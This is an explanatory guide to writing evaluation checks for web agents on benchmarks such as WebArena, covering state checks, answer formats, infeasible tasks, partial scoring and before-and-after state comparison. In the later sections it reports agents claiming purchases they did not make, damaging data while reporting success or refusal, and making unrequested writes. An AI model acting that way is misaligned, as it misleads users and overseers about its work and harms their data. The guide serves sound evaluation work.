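# How to write evaluation functions for agents that act on real websites

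## What an evaluation function does, and why real websites need hand-written ones

A web agent is a language model that operates a browser. A person gives it an instruction in ordinary language, called the intent. The model reads the current page, takes an action such as clicking or typing, reads the resulting page, and repeats this until it stops, often with a written answer. The record of one run, including its observations, actions and final answer, is called the trajectory. To measure how often an agent succeeds, testers pair each task with an evaluation function, a program that takes the finished run and returns a score, usually 1 or 0. An evaluation function consists of one or more checks, each of which tests a single condition.

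For example, an agent on a shopping site might be told to "order the cheapest desk lamp rated four stars or higher, leave the order page open, and tell me the total with shipping." After the run, a state check would search the shop's data for an order containing that lamp. A navigation check would test whether the browser ended on that order's page. A response check would compare the total the agent reported with a reference answer, the correct figure an annotator worked out beforehand.

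Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *WebArena*, the founding benchmark for this kind of test, put the idea into a formula. A site is always in some state, meaning everything its databases and pages hold at that moment, and each action takes it from one state to the next. At step $t$ the agent chooses an action $a_t$ from the intent, its current observation and the history of earlier observations and actions. When the run stops at step $T$, its score is

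$$r(\mathbf{a}_1^T, \mathbf{s}_1^T)$$

where $\mathbf{a}_1^T$ is the whole sequence of actions and $\mathbf{s}_1^T$ the sequence of states that the site passed through, or $r(a, s)$ for short.

The function needs both arguments. In WebArena, the agent submits its answer as text in its last action, a stop command, so $a$ contains the reported price of the lamp. The order is in $s$, which also contains information the agent never saw. *AutoWebWorld* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an "Add to cart" button. The page changes after the click, but an observer who sees only the page cannot confirm that the cart's internal record has the right item, quantity and discount. An evaluation function with access to the shop's database can check that record directly.

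An evaluation function can also misjudge a run in either direction. If the state check on the lamp task only tests whether the newest order contains a lamp, an agent that buys the most expensive one passes. This is a false positive, a failed run scored as a pass. If the response check requires the exact text "$34.90" and the agent writes "34.90 dollars", a run that did what the user wanted scores zero, which is a false negative. The two errors can cancel out in an average, so a benchmark may report a plausible success rate while crediting the wrong runs.

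### Scoring the result instead of the route

Scoring a run would take less work if you recorded a person doing the task once and compared the agent's actions with the recording. Several earlier benchmarks worked like this. Zhou and colleagues cite Mind2Web, a collection of human demonstrations on real websites, and VirtualHome, which simulates household chores.

But a website offers many ways to do the same thing. An agent can reach the desk lamps through the search box or the category menu. It can sort them by price or read down the list, and filter by rating before or after that. Five independent choices with two options each make $2^5 = 32$ different action sequences that all place the same order, and the recording contains only one of them. Requiring a match with the recording would make the other 31 false negatives. Actual runs can vary even more because they often involve more decisions.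 In the *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), which describes a family of models trained to operate computers, the largest model needed a median of ten decisions for the WebArena-style tasks that it completed, and 93 for the longest.

Comparing an agent's actions with a recording can also be too lenient when it gives credit for each step. An agent that repeats the whole demonstration but never presses "Place order" gets credit for nearly every step, even though it hasn't bought anything. If a benchmark uses saved pages, as Mind2Web does, the agent can visit only the states cached during data collection, so some alternative routes are unavailable.

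WebArena (Zhou et al.) therefore scores "functional correctness", meaning whether the run achieved the goal, whatever path it took. This requires working sites whose data a program can inspect afterwards.

### WebArena's sites, tasks and scores

Zhou and colleagues chose which sites to build by going through about 200 examples from their own browsing histories and picking the most prominent categories. They built one site for each category from open-source software and filled most of the sites with data from real counterparts.

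| Site | Software | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Shop | Adobe Magento | about 90,000 products in over 300 categories; a customer with more than 35 past orders |
| Shop administration | Magento's admin portal | Magento's official sample data; an owner with full rights |
| Forum | Postmill, an open-source counterpart of Reddit | 95 forums, 127,390 posts, 661,781 users |
| Code hosting | GitLab | 300 repositories, over 1,000 accounts with commits |
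| Map | OpenStreetMap | the northeastern United States |

The set also includes an offline Wikipedia, user manuals, a calculator and a scratchpad. The agent starts each task logged in as a particular user, so "my orders" in an intent means that user's orders.

WebArena has 812 intents, made by filling in variables in 241 templates. The intents fall into three categories. Information-seeking tasks require an answer in words ("When was the last time I bought shampoo"). Navigation tasks require the agent to reach a certain page, such as the list of merge requests assigned to the user. Content and configuration tasks require the agent to change something on the site, such as deleting a scammer's reviews. These categories correspond roughly to response, navigation and state checks, though one task may need several checks. Many tasks need state checks, since the *NorthCUA Technical Report* counts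 374 that change a site's state in WebArena-Verified, a later version of the 812 tasks. Each state check needs a locator and a rule. The locator is the query, API call or page selector that fetches the relevant data, and the rule compares that data with what the intent requires.

In 2023 the best agent, built on GPT-4, completed 14.41% of the tasks. Five computer science students completed 78.24% of a sample containing one task from each of 170 templates. About half of the students' failures came from misreading the intent or leaving the answer or the work incomplete, so even the human figure depends on how clearly the tasks are worded.

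The gap has since nearly closed. NorthCUA-Pro reaches 73.9% on WebArena-Verified, and GPT-6 Astra reached 71.6% in a run by NorthCUA-Pro's developers. Steel.dev, a vendor that compiles mostly self-reported results, lists WebTactix first on the original tasks with 74.3%. That figure is 594 successes out of 799 tasks. It would be 73.2% over all 812 tasks if the 13 omitted ones counted as failures. None of these numbers is strictly comparable with the students' 78.24%, since the tasks, the checks or the denominator differ.

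Bad checks matter more as scores rise. When the best agent failed six tasks in seven, a few dozen bad checks were a minor problem. NorthCUA-Pro and GPT-6 Astra are 2.3 points apart, or about 19 tasks, and a modest number of bad checks could produce or erase a lead of that size.

### Why someone has to write the checks

On a small artificial page, nobody has to write the evaluation function by hand. A program that draws a toy calendar, picks 14 March at random and tells the agent to select it already has the correct answer, so it can generate thousands of such tasks, each with a correct check. Zhou and colleagues list MiniWoB++, a well-known set of simplified web tasks, among the environments that verify outcomes but lack realism and variety.

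In a shop with 90,000 imported products, by contrast, no program placed the cheapest four-star desk lamp, so a person has to find it, check whether two lamps tie, work out the shipping, and record the result. For WebArena's questions, two annotators worked out each reference answer, and a third resolved any disagreements. Three WebArena authors, all proficient in JavaScript, wrote the programs for the remaining tasks. Annotating a task meant carrying it out in full and inspecting the states along the way.

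Templates save only some of this labour, because tasks that share a template can need different checks. In the template "create a {{site1}} account identical to my {{site2}} one", if the first slot is the forum, the locator has to find an account in Postmill. If it is the shop, the locator has to find one in Magento, which stores its customers differently. "Fork metaseq" and "Fork all repos from Facebook" also share a template. Zhou and colleagues mention the pair because the second task is harder for the agent. It is also harder to check, because someone must find out which Facebook repositories exist on this copy of GitLab, and the check must then confirm that every one was forked.

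The rule has exceptions, because when an answer depends only on tidy records, a single query can compute it for every instance of a template. The name of the customer with the most cancelled orders is plausibly such an answer. *WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh et al., 2026) reports that WorkArena, a benchmark built on the workplace software ServiceNow, gets 19,912 instances from 33 templates. So the work does not always grow with the number of tasks, but it does grow with the number of distinct things they ask for, and a more varied benchmark therefore takes more work.

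Kerboua and colleagues had people write and check every task in their benchmark, a successor to WebArena with 20 self-hosted applications and 300 tasks, each with its own template. An annotator writes the intent and drafts the success criteria. A language-model agent then attempts the task, and the team drops it if the agent solves it on the first try. For each remaining task, a second annotator confirms on the running application that it is feasible and finalizes the criteria. The best agents complete 62.3% of the final tasks.

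### Sites that come with their own checks

Another option is to generate the site together with the task, which gives real pages the same advantage as the toy calendar. Two projects from early 2026 take this approach.

In AutoWebWorld, Wu and colleagues write the rules first and derive the site from them. A language model drafts a finite-state machine that specifies the pages, the variables on each page (search text, filters, cart contents), and the precondition and effect of every action. A coding agent then builds a matching site. Breadth-first search through the possible states finds action sequences that end in a goal state, and a browser script replays each one and discards those the site cannot execute. A language model then writes an instruction to fit each remaining sequence. Because the solution is known before the instruction is written, no annotator has to find it. The method yielded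 11,663 verified trajectories on 29 sites, at about four cents per trajectory.

It cannot capture anything outside the specification. The sites are front ends with mock data, and their internal state contains only the variables that the state machine lists; the design rules require the generator to leave out any variable that affects neither success nor later moves. In a real shop, a careful state check can catch an agent that orders the lamp twice or overwrites the saved address. In a generated shop, such an accident leaves a trace only if the specification provided for it. Wu and colleagues argue that their sites are not too easy, since Claude 4 Sonnet completed 16% of the tasks there against 26.11% on WebVoyager, a benchmark on live websites. But the 16% is four successes on 25 tasks from two sites, and strangely worded tasks can produce a low score just as hard ones can.

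Chae, Park and Ritter (2026) stay closer to existing sites in *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*. In their framework, VeriEnv, a coding agent uses screenshots of a real website to build a working copy, with a database and a programming interface for reading it. A language model then writes tasks, along with short programs that compute the answers. On a cloned apartment site, one task is to find the first listing in Columbus, Ohio, when sorted by price. The program runs the same search through the interface, and the name it returns becomes the reference answer. They produced 7,400 tasks on 149 sites, at an average cost of $3.60 per site.

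Four graduate students reviewed a small sample of 15 instances from each of two subsets. They judged 90% of the tasks executable, but only 76% of the automatic checks correctly determined whether the agent had completed the task. The most common cause of error was that resetting a cloned site refilled its database without preserving the random seed, so the listings changed while the stored answer stayed the same. Chae and colleagues report that rerunning the programs reliably detects and repairs these errors. The loss of realism is harder to repair. The copies are not identical to the originals, sites built around video or PDF files use placeholders, and the interface deliberately excludes payment and authentication. A check on the lamp task therefore could not use the interface to find out whether the customer had paid.

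Both projects are mainly meant to produce training data, where volume can make up for some bad checks. Checks can't be used for measurement if a quarter of them are wrong, because that error rate is more than ten times the gap between the two leading agents above. Hand-written checks on real software are still better for measurement, provided that their authors test them.

### Self-hosted sites and the live web

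All of this requires that the testers run the site themselves. WebArena provides each site as a Docker image, a package that contains the software and its database. To reset the site, the testers delete the running copy and start a new one from the image, which takes between a few seconds and a minute. This restores the reset state, the fixed starting data that the annotators used to write their answers. The cheapest four-star lamp is therefore the same in every run, and any order that appears in the database during a run must have come from the agent.

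That last inference holds only if the reset happens before the run. Zhou and colleagues provide reset scripts but note that many tasks only read data and do not need them. Kerboua and colleagues object that WebArena keeps its state from one task to the next, so one agent's changes can contaminate later evaluations. If an earlier task already bought the lamp, a check for such an order will pass an agent that did nothing. WebArena-Pro restores every application before every task.

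On the live web, a tester can't read or restore a site's database. Running the lamp task on a real shop would charge a real card and ship a real lamp, and the second run would start from an account that already had the order. Prices and stock change between runs, so reference answers go out of date. Many sites also block automated visitors. Chae and colleagues had to drop 80 of the 300 tasks in Mind2Web-Online, a live benchmark, because of such blocking, and Wu and colleagues kept only the nine most stable of WebVoyager's 15 sites. Live benchmarks can cover more sites, with well over 100 in Mind2Web-Online compared with six in WebArena, but a person or a language model has to score each run from the agent's screenshots, actions and final answer.

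## Writing the task so that success can be checked

Testers who host their own copy of a site can read its data after a run, but whoever writes the task must decide while drafting it what counts as done and what evidence would show it. That evidence can be the site's data, the page the browser ended on, the agent's answer, or some combination. The writer must also state in the intent everything the checks will require.

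An invented task for a self-hosted shop will serve as the running example:

> Add the cheapest ergonomic chair rated four stars or better to my wish list, leave its product page open, and tell me its price and delivery time.

In the reset state the user's wish list is empty. The right chair costs $129.00, and its page gives a delivery time of 3 to 5 business days. The evaluation function needs five checks:

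| Check | Kind | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | State | The wish list contains the right chair |
| 2 | State | The wish list contains nothing else |
| 3 | Navigation | The browser ends on that chair's product page |
| 4 | Response | The answer gives the price as $129.00 |
| 5 | Response | The answer gives the delivery time as 3 to 5 business days |

The intent doesn't include check 2, but a user who asked for one chair wouldn't want ten. Without check 2, an agent could satisfy check 1 by adding every ergonomic chair in the shop to the list.

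It helps to confirm that every requirement in the intent has a check and that every check matches a requirement. If a requirement has no check, a run can pass without meeting it. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks from XLANG Lab and collaborators, gives the example of a request for the shortest walking route. If the evaluator checks only the waypoints, an agent that submits a driving route gets credit.

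If a check requires something the intent doesn't mention, an agent can do what the user asked and still fail. For example, WebArena-Verified, ServiceNow's revision of WebArena, may confirm a new forum post by looking for the browser's form submission and the server's reply. An agent that creates the post through the site's API submits no form, so it fails this check even though the intent didn't say to use the form. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) compares browser agents with agents that use APIs, so it keeps WebArena-Verified's intents but goes back to checking outcomes.

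### Words with more than one reading

The chair intent is ambiguous in several ways. "Cheapest" could refer to the listed price or to the price with shipping. A chair might count as ergonomic because of its name, its category or a line in its description. The shop might display an average rating of 3.9 as four stars. If two sensible readings lead to different chairs, an agent can follow one of them and still be marked as failing.

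The writer can spell out the intended reading, but a few such clarifications make the intent sound like a contract. It is often better to choose data for which every plausible reading gives the same answer. Suppose the $129.00 chair is the cheapest with or without shipping, has "ergonomic" in both its name and its category, averages 4.4 stars, and has a single delivery estimate on its page. Then the intent can stay as a person would say it. This takes more work, because the writer has to compute the answer under each reading and look for another chair if the answers differ.

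The instructions Zhou and colleagues gave WebArena's annotators tend to make success harder to check. Annotators had to write high-level intents, so "post a greeting message on science subreddit" was acceptable and "click the science subreddit" was not. They also had to make common tasks more unusual by adding constraints. For example, creating an account became copying an account from one site to another. The new task is more interesting, but someone has to decide which fields of the two accounts must match and what to do about fields that exist on only one of the sites.

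WebArena had two people annotate each reference answer, which gave some protection against such problems, and the team often discussed difficult tasks together. But answering twice catches an ambiguous question only if the two people read it differently. The annotators were the authors, who had also written the intents, and one outsider. They may well have shared assumptions that an agent would lack.

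*OSWorld 2.0* tests the wording more directly by having two annotators independently carry out each finished task from start to end. They check whether the instruction and the environment contain enough information to solve the task, and whether the scoring captures the intended outcome. If the annotators disagree, the team revises the task, and removes it if it stays ambiguous.

### Rewriting the intent to fit the check

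Even when it is clear which chair the task refers to, an agent can report its price as "$129", "129.00 USD" or "a hundred and twenty-nine dollars". The check has to accept all of these, or the task has to specify the format.

ServiceNow's *Removing LLM-Based Evaluation* states the required answer format in the task's intent. For example, the new intent for WebArena's task 107 asks for "the monthly count of successful orders from May to December 2022" and specifies a list of objects, each with a "month" field and a "count" field. The format is a variable in the task's template, so each instance can have its own. A program can then parse the answer, convert variants such as "Jan" and "January" to one form, and compare the answer value by value.

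Agents lose points when a task doesn't state the format its check requires. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) had people review runs that the original checks had marked as failed, from agents based on GPT-5.5 on a 165-task subset of WebArena. In each of four settings, the reviewers found between 9 and 14 runs that had satisfied the user's request, and strict formatting was among the common causes. These runs were a large share of the agents' successes, which numbered 57 to 63 after correction.

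When the answer is a definite value, stating the format is an easy fix. The chair intent would need one more sentence: "Give the price in dollars and the delivery time as a range of business days." This doesn't make the chair easier to find, though it reveals that the delivery time is a range.

The agent's score now reflects how well it follows a format as well as how well it uses the website. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, recommend stating the required format in the task and consider ignoring it a real failure. That is fair if another program will read the answer, but less so if a person will. ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified* argues that modern models rarely have trouble producing valid JSON, the structured text format the benchmark requires. This is probably true of the models near the top of the leaderboard.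 A stated format can still leave gaps. For example, Task 107 doesn't specify whether a month without successful orders should appear with a count of zero or be left out.

Some questions have no single correct answer, whatever format the task specifies. One WebArena intent asked, "What are the main criticisms of this product? Please extract the relevant sentences." Two careful readers could choose different sentences and both be right. ServiceNow replaced it with "List all review titles with 2 stars or below for this product," which has one correct answer that a program can check by exact comparison.

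The replacement also tests different skills. The original required the agent to read the reviews, recognize complaints and judge which mattered most, while the replacement requires it to find the low-rated reviews and copy their titles. This can miss a serious complaint in a five-star review, and a title like "Disappointed" doesn't show what went wrong. I expect most agents to find the replacement easier, except that it is stricter about completeness, since leaving out one title fails the whole task.

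A task writer who wants to know whether agents can summarize criticism has to keep the question open-ended and accept a model or a person as the grader. If a benchmark replaces all such questions, its scores measure how well agents look things up.

### Tasks that cannot be done

People sometimes ask for things that a website can't provide. WebArena includes such infeasible tasks. One is "Tell me the contact number of OneStopShop", which is infeasible because the shop's site lists no number. Others are infeasible because the user lacks permission or the site lacks the function. The reference answer for all of them is "N/A", and an agent passes by giving an equivalent reply.

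Infeasible tasks measure whether an agent admits failure instead of inventing a phone number, but they also reward giving up. Zhou and colleagues ran GPT-4 with and without a hint to stop if it believed a task was impossible. With the hint, it got 77.78% of the infeasible tasks right, compared with 44.44% without it. However, it also declared 54.9% of the feasible tasks impossible, and its success rate on feasible tasks fell from 13.02% without the hint to 8.63% with it.

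The percentages imply that 36 of the 812 tasks are infeasible. With the hint, GPT-4 got 12 more infeasible tasks right but 34 fewer feasible ones, so its overall score was 11.70%, compared with 14.41% without the hint. An agent that answered "N/A" to everything would have scored 4.4%, not far below the 5.05% of text-bison-001, the weakest model tested. A benchmark with infeasible tasks should report them separately, as Zhou and colleagues did, because a single average doesn't show these differences.

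The problem is worse when an agent can pass without even claiming that the task is impossible. In tau-bench, a benchmark where agents handle customer requests for an airline and a retailer, some requests break the rules, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The agent should leave the database unchanged in these cases, and the evaluation function checks for that. Zhu and colleagues point out that an agent that does nothing also passes. Since 38% of the airline tasks are of this kind, an agent that returned empty responses scored 38% on the airline part, ahead of a GPT-4o agent with 35%. The flaw matters much less in the retail part, where only 6% of the tasks are unsolvable. WebArena's model grader had a related flaw and accepted an empty reply where the reference answer was "N/A".

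WebArena-Verified replaces "N/A" with status codes. The agent has to name the reason for the failure, and ServiceNow's *Agent Response Schema* defines five:

| Status code | When the agent should use it |
|---|---|
| NOT_FOUND_ERROR | The item, user or issue does not exist |
| ACTION_NOT_ALLOWED_ERROR | The site does not support the action |
| PERMISSION_DENIED_ERROR | The user lacks authorization |
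| DATA_VALIDATION_ERROR | Input is missing or has an invalid format |
| UNKNOWN_ERROR | Something unexpected happened, such as an unreachable site |

The code the agent reports must match exactly, but its free-text explanation does not affect the score. According to ServiceNow's *Handling of Unachievable Tasks*, an agent that guesses among $M$ codes will be right about $1/M$ of the time, or 20% with five codes. That holds for random guesses, but if most of a benchmark's infeasible tasks involve missing items, an agent that always reports NOT_FOUND_ERROR will do much better than 20%.

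The codes can also produce false negatives. For example, a user without admin rights might ask the agent to delete a project on a site that hides the delete button from such users. The expected code is PERMISSION_DENIED_ERROR, but an agent that sees no button might reasonably conclude that the site doesn't support deletion. The writer should choose cases where the site shows the reason, such as in an error message.

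An infeasible version of the chair task might add "under $50" when no such chair exists. Its evaluation function should require both NOT_FOUND_ERROR and an empty wish list. An agent that did nothing would pass a check of the list alone, and an agent that added the $129.00 chair before reporting failure would pass a check of the code alone. The writer can make guessing even less useful by adding a feasible version with "under $150", because an agent that always gives up would then pass one task and fail the other.

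Some testers drop infeasible tasks. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* keeps 581 tasks, all feasible. Dropping them makes the scores easier to interpret, but the scores no longer show whether an agent will admit that it can't do a task.

Status codes are useful on feasible tasks too. An agent may run out of steps while it happens to be on the right page, and a navigation check alone would pass it. ServiceNow prevents this by requiring the agent to report success explicitly. The agent must also report whether it retrieved, changed or navigated to something, so it fails if it was supposed to read a value but only opened the page. The chair task fits this scheme poorly because it involves all three, so its writer would have to tell the agent which label to use or split the task.

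### All-or-nothing and partial scores

Once the checks exist, the evaluation function has to combine their results. WebArena passes a task only if the run meets every requirement, as *Secure-CUA* (2026), a study of attacks on computer-use agents, notes in describing its setup. If check $k$ returns $c_k = 1$ for a pass and 0 for a failure, the score for a task with $m$ checks is

$$r = \prod_{k=1}^{m} c_k$$

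If any check scores zero, the product is zero. This suits the chair task, since a user with the wrong chair on the list gains little from a correct delivery time. But errors in the checks also accumulate. If each of the five checks independently rejects 3% of correct runs, then $1 - 0.97^5$, or about 14%, of correct runs fail. Adding a check makes false positives less likely and false negatives more likely, so every check should correspond to something the user would care about.

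The alternative is partial credit. Gan and colleagues divide each task into subgoals and define progress after step $t$ as

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} z_{k,t}$$

where $z_{k,t}$ is 1 if the evidence shows that subgoal $k$ holds at that point. Progress can fall as well as rise. An agent on the chair task might reach the product page and then leave it to look at the wish list, losing the point for check 3. A record of progress shows when that happened, whereas the final zero does not.

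A partial score depends heavily on how the writer divides the task. An agent that answers both questions correctly but ends on the wrong page with the wrong chair on the list passes two checks of five and scores 40%. If the writer had combined price and delivery time into one check, the same run would score 25%. Partial credit can also bring back the reward for doing nothing. An idle agent leaves no unwanted items on the wish list, so it passes check 2 and scores 20%. Under the all-or-nothing rule, check 2 is harmless, but under partial scoring it should count only if check 1 passes.

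*OSWorld 2.0* shows why benchmarks use partial scores anyway. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours and have an average of 27.25 checkpoints each. On such tasks, an all-or-nothing score gives the same zero to an agent that achieves nothing and to one that misses only a final verification step. Every model in the comparison scored zero on the longest tasks, which take over 163 minutes. The benchmark therefore reports both a binary and a partial score. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), which describes a system for running agents on long tasks, defines the binary score as counting only tasks with a final score of 1 and the partial score as the average over all 108 tasks.

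| Agent on OSWorld 2.0 | Binary score (%) | Partial score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, several actions per step | 20.6 | 54.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, several actions per step | 18.2 | 48.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one action per step | 13.9 | 49.1 |
| GPT-5.5, several actions per step | 13.0 | 49.5 |

The last three rows have nearly the same partial score, but their binary scores range from 13.0% to 18.2%, so neither score can be converted into the other. The choice of score can also change which model leads. *OSWorld 2.0* ranks Claude Opus 4.7 with several actions per step ahead of GPT-5.5 on finished tasks but slightly behind it on partial credit. The gap in finished tasks is only five or six of the 108, so it may not be strong evidence of which model is better.

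An agent's partial score can be much higher than its binary score. If an agent passed each of 27 checkpoints with a probability of 95%, independently of the others, its partial score would be 95% and its binary score $0.95^{27}$, or about 25%. Real checkpoints are not independent. Claude Opus 4.8 had a partial score of 54.8%. If checkpoints were independent, its binary score would have been practically zero, but it was 20.6%. The model must have completed some tasks and fallen far short on others, and the average partial score alone doesn't show this.

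Readers can mistakenly compare a partial score from one source with a binary score from another. *Qwen-CUA* (2026), a report on a family of computer-use models, gives its largest model 21.2% binary and 53.3% partial on OSWorld 2.0. Comparing that 53.3% with Claude Opus 4.8's binary score of 20.6% would make the Qwen model appear more than twice as good. The two models are close when compared on the same type of score, with Qwen 0.6 points ahead on the binary score and 1.5 points behind on the partial one.

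Scores reported under the same name can still be measured differently. Language models decide 11.53% of the total score on OSWorld 2.0. OSWorld 2.0 used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for this part, while *LongHorizon-Harness* used qwen3.7-plus, the same model that powered the agent under test.

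## Checking what changed in the environment

The first two checks of the chair task concern the user's wish list. The shop's own record of the list is the best evidence for them, and the agent's closing message is weaker. In *REAL*, a benchmark of 112 tasks on replicas of 11 popular websites, Garg, Caples and colleagues describe an agent that had to put two items in a cart. It added one, clicked the wrong button for the other, checked out anyway and finished as if it had bought both. When Gan and colleagues reviewed failed runs, they also ranked the site's state and records first, followed by screenshots from before and after, the results of the agent's actions, its final answer and, last, the model's own notes.

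In the chair example, the state check's locator might fetch the product numbers on the user's wish list, and its condition might test whether they include the right chair's number. Either part can fail on its own, because the locator can fetch the wrong record or the condition can give the wrong result for the right record.

### Three kinds of locator

WebArena used three kinds of locator, depending on what was feasible for each task. A database query reads the stored records. An API call uses the interface that the site offers to other programs. A page selector is a line of JavaScript that picks one element out of a web page and reads its text.

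| Locator | What can break it | What the tester needs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database query | An upgrade that changes the tables | Access to the server | Learning how the software stores its data |
| Site API | A new API version | An account or access token | Finding a call that covers the data, if one exists |
| Page selector | A redesign, a changed label, a list split over several pages | A logged-in browser | Repairs after each change to the page |

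A database query is usually the best way to check a wish list. In Magento, the software behind WebArena's shop, it returns every product number on the list, however the page displays them. But whoever writes the query has to learn the tables first, and their names aren't always obvious. For example, Magento keeps shopping carts in a table called "quote".

A page selector is quicker to write, and it reads what a user would see. A query may find a forum post that no reader can open because it is being held for moderation. Page selectors are also common. *WebChoreArena* (2025), a set of longer and more tedious tasks on WebArena's sites, follows WebArena's protocol and describes its state checks as extracting text from designated page elements after the run.

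A page selector also has to open the right page. Some WebArena tasks ask the agent to upvote the newest post in a forum. In *Incorrect Ground Truth URLs for Tasks #584, #407, and #408*, GitHub user Lh-Ty reported that the checks for two of these tasks open older posts, probably because the annotator had sorted the forum by popularity. An agent that upvotes the actual newest post would then fail. Another task asks for a new karaoke forum with certain words in its sidebar. Lh-Ty proposed that its check open the forum's edit page instead of its front page, and a project description copied by Ecosyste.ms includes the same correction. These are users' reports, but anyone with a copy of the site can check them in a few minutes.

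ServiceNow's *Network Event-Based Evaluation* describes an evaluator that reads a recording of the requests between browser and server, including their addresses and the server's status codes, instead of using page selectors. Moving the "Add to Wish List" button doesn't change the request it sends, so the check still works after most redesigns. Testers can also correct a faulty check and rescore old runs without starting the site.

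According to its abstract, *WebArena Verified* verifies backend state, meaning the data on the server, but a recorded request shows only what the browser sent and how the server replied. If an agent adds the chair to the wish list and later removes it, a check that looks only for the first request passes even though the list is empty. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* uses such requests only as additional evidence that its browser agent succeeded. Testers who can read the database can save its contents before and after each run, which also lets them rescore the run later.

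### "Post to ask whether I need a car in NYC"

One of the examples that Zhou and colleagues print in full is a check for a forum post. It has four lines:

| Line | What it does |
|---|---|
| `url = locate_latest_post_url(s)` | Finds the address of the latest post in the site's state `s` |
| `body = locate_latest_post_body(s)` | Opens that post and reads its text with a page selector |
| `must_include(url, "/f/nyc")` | Passes if the address contains the New York forum's path |
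| `must_include(body, "a car in NYC")` | Passes if the text contains this phrase |

The first two lines are the locators and the last two the conditions. The check accepts any route to the post, and it correctly fails an agent that writes the question but never submits it. It also makes mistakes in both directions:

| What the agent posts | Result | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| "Never park a car in NYC", in the New York forum | Pass | Fail |
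| The right question, three times | Pass | Fail |
| "Do I need a car in New York City?", in the New York forum | Fail | Pass |
| "Do I need a car if I live in NYC?", in the New York forum | Fail | Pass |
| "Do I need a car in NYC?", in a forum for car owners | Fail | Arguably pass |

The false positives at the top occur because the check tests for a phrase and reads only one post. "Never park a car in NYC" contains the phrase but isn't a question. The check misses the duplicates because its locator returns only the latest post. If the site had a forum called "nycjobs", it would also satisfy the third line, because its path begins with "/f/nyc".

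The false negatives are less serious than they look, since the intent puts the question in quotation marks and many agents will copy it. An agent that rewrites the question in better English risks failing the check, though a user would see no reason for it to fail. The error in the last row comes from the task as much as the check, because the intent doesn't name a forum. The result can also depend on the page's layout. An agent that puts the question in the post's title and leaves the body empty passes only if the selected page element includes the title.

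Most of this is easy to fix. The locator can fetch every post the user has created since the run began, and the conditions can require exactly one post and an exact match on the forum's name. Accepting "New York City" as well as "NYC" takes one more line. It is harder to write a rule that tests whether the text asks a question, so the task writer has to decide whether that check matters enough to use a model grader.

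### Comparing before and after

"Every post since the run began" is a comparison between two states of the site. The same idea gives a better check for the wish list than a search for the chair. In pseudocode:

```
before = read_account(user)        # after the reset, before the agent starts
if CHAIR is in before.wish_list:
    stop and report a faulty setup

run the agent
wait until the account data stops changing
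after = read_account(user)

added   = items in after.wish_list that are not in before.wish_list
removed = items in before.wish_list that are not in after.wish_list

pass if  added contains exactly one item
    and  its product number is CHAIR and its quantity is 1
    and  removed is empty
    and  after.cart has the same contents as before.cart
    and  after.orders has the same contents as before.orders
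```

`CHAIR` is the product number that the annotator recorded. A number is safer than a name because two listings can have similar names, and a shop can edit either name. The check tests quantity because some shops raise it to two after a second click on "Add to Wish List". The line about removed items has no effect in the running example, where the list starts empty, but it lets the task writer reuse the check for an account whose list already has items.

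The cart and order conditions compare contents rather than timestamps because shop software often updates a record's timestamp when nothing the user cares about has changed. An agent that puts the chair in the cart by mistake and then removes it still passes. An agent that orders the chair and then cancels the order fails if the shop keeps cancelled orders on record. This seems right because the user would find an order they never asked for.

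### Side effects

A check that looks only for the wanted change can't detect an unwanted one. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) shows this with a task in a workplace system for managing change requests. Three models damaged the data in a total of 20 runs. In 18 of them, the agent left the request's status alone and edited something else, such as its description or implementation plan. The benchmark's check scored all 18 as successes because it read only the columns named in the goal. A comparison of the whole state found the damage.

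Reading the transcript doesn't solve this either. In some runs, an agent appeared to refuse the task but had already changed the data, so a grader who read only the transcript would have recorded a safe refusal. The study's hypothesis was that agents generally do this, but its preregistered test counted against that. One held-out model damaged the data in 12 runs and reported the task as completed every time, while another damaged it in four runs and presented one of them as a refusal. How often transcripts mislead therefore depends on the model, which is another reason to check the state of the environment.

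The frequency of side effects depends heavily on the tasks. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models across 2,211 model-task combinations and found writes that the user had not authorized in 15.2% of all runs and 12.8% of the runs that achieved the goal. But its tasks contain deliberate traps, such as a request to send an email when the user might mean any of several emails. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) found that unrequested writes were rare on its simpler tasks, though its checks would have passed runs that contained them. It measured these writes by reading the requests that agents sent. It couldn't do this for its browser agent, because a recorded click that submits a form looks the same as one that opens a menu. For a browser agent, the comparison therefore has to use the site's data.

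REAL builds such a comparison into its websites. Each replica keeps its state in localStorage, a store of named values inside the browser. When the agent finishes, it opens the address `/submit`, and the test program captures the final store. The program compares this with the initial store and checks the differences against a list of assertions, each of which names a key and its expected value. The run passes only if every assertion matches exactly. Opening `/clear` restores the default state, and anyone can open `/finish` during a run to see what has changed so far. This makes checks much easier to write, because a task author can do the task by hand and then read the keys off that page.

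REAL's definition doesn't penalize changes that no assertion checks. In one task, the agent must book a stay in London and message the landlord. If the assertions cover only those two actions, an agent that also books a room in Paris can pass. Exact matching is also a poor test of the message, because a good message can be worded in many ways. Because Garg and colleagues let agents run JavaScript in the page, an agent could in principle write a booking into the site's data store without using the booking form. Keeping the data in a database on the server makes this harder.

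*Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark of tasks on workplace APIs, closes the gap for unmentioned changes. It compares the initial state $S_0$ with the final state $S_1$ and lists every record that the run added, deleted or updated:

$$\Delta S = \mathrm{Diff}(S_0, S_1)$$

Each assertion gives a type of change, a table, conditions on the fields, and the number of records that should match. For the chair, the assertion would require one added record in the wish-list table with the chair's product number. If $\Delta S$ contains any change that the assertions don't account for, the task scores zero, so the task's author no longer has to think of the cart, the orders and every other place where an agent could do harm.

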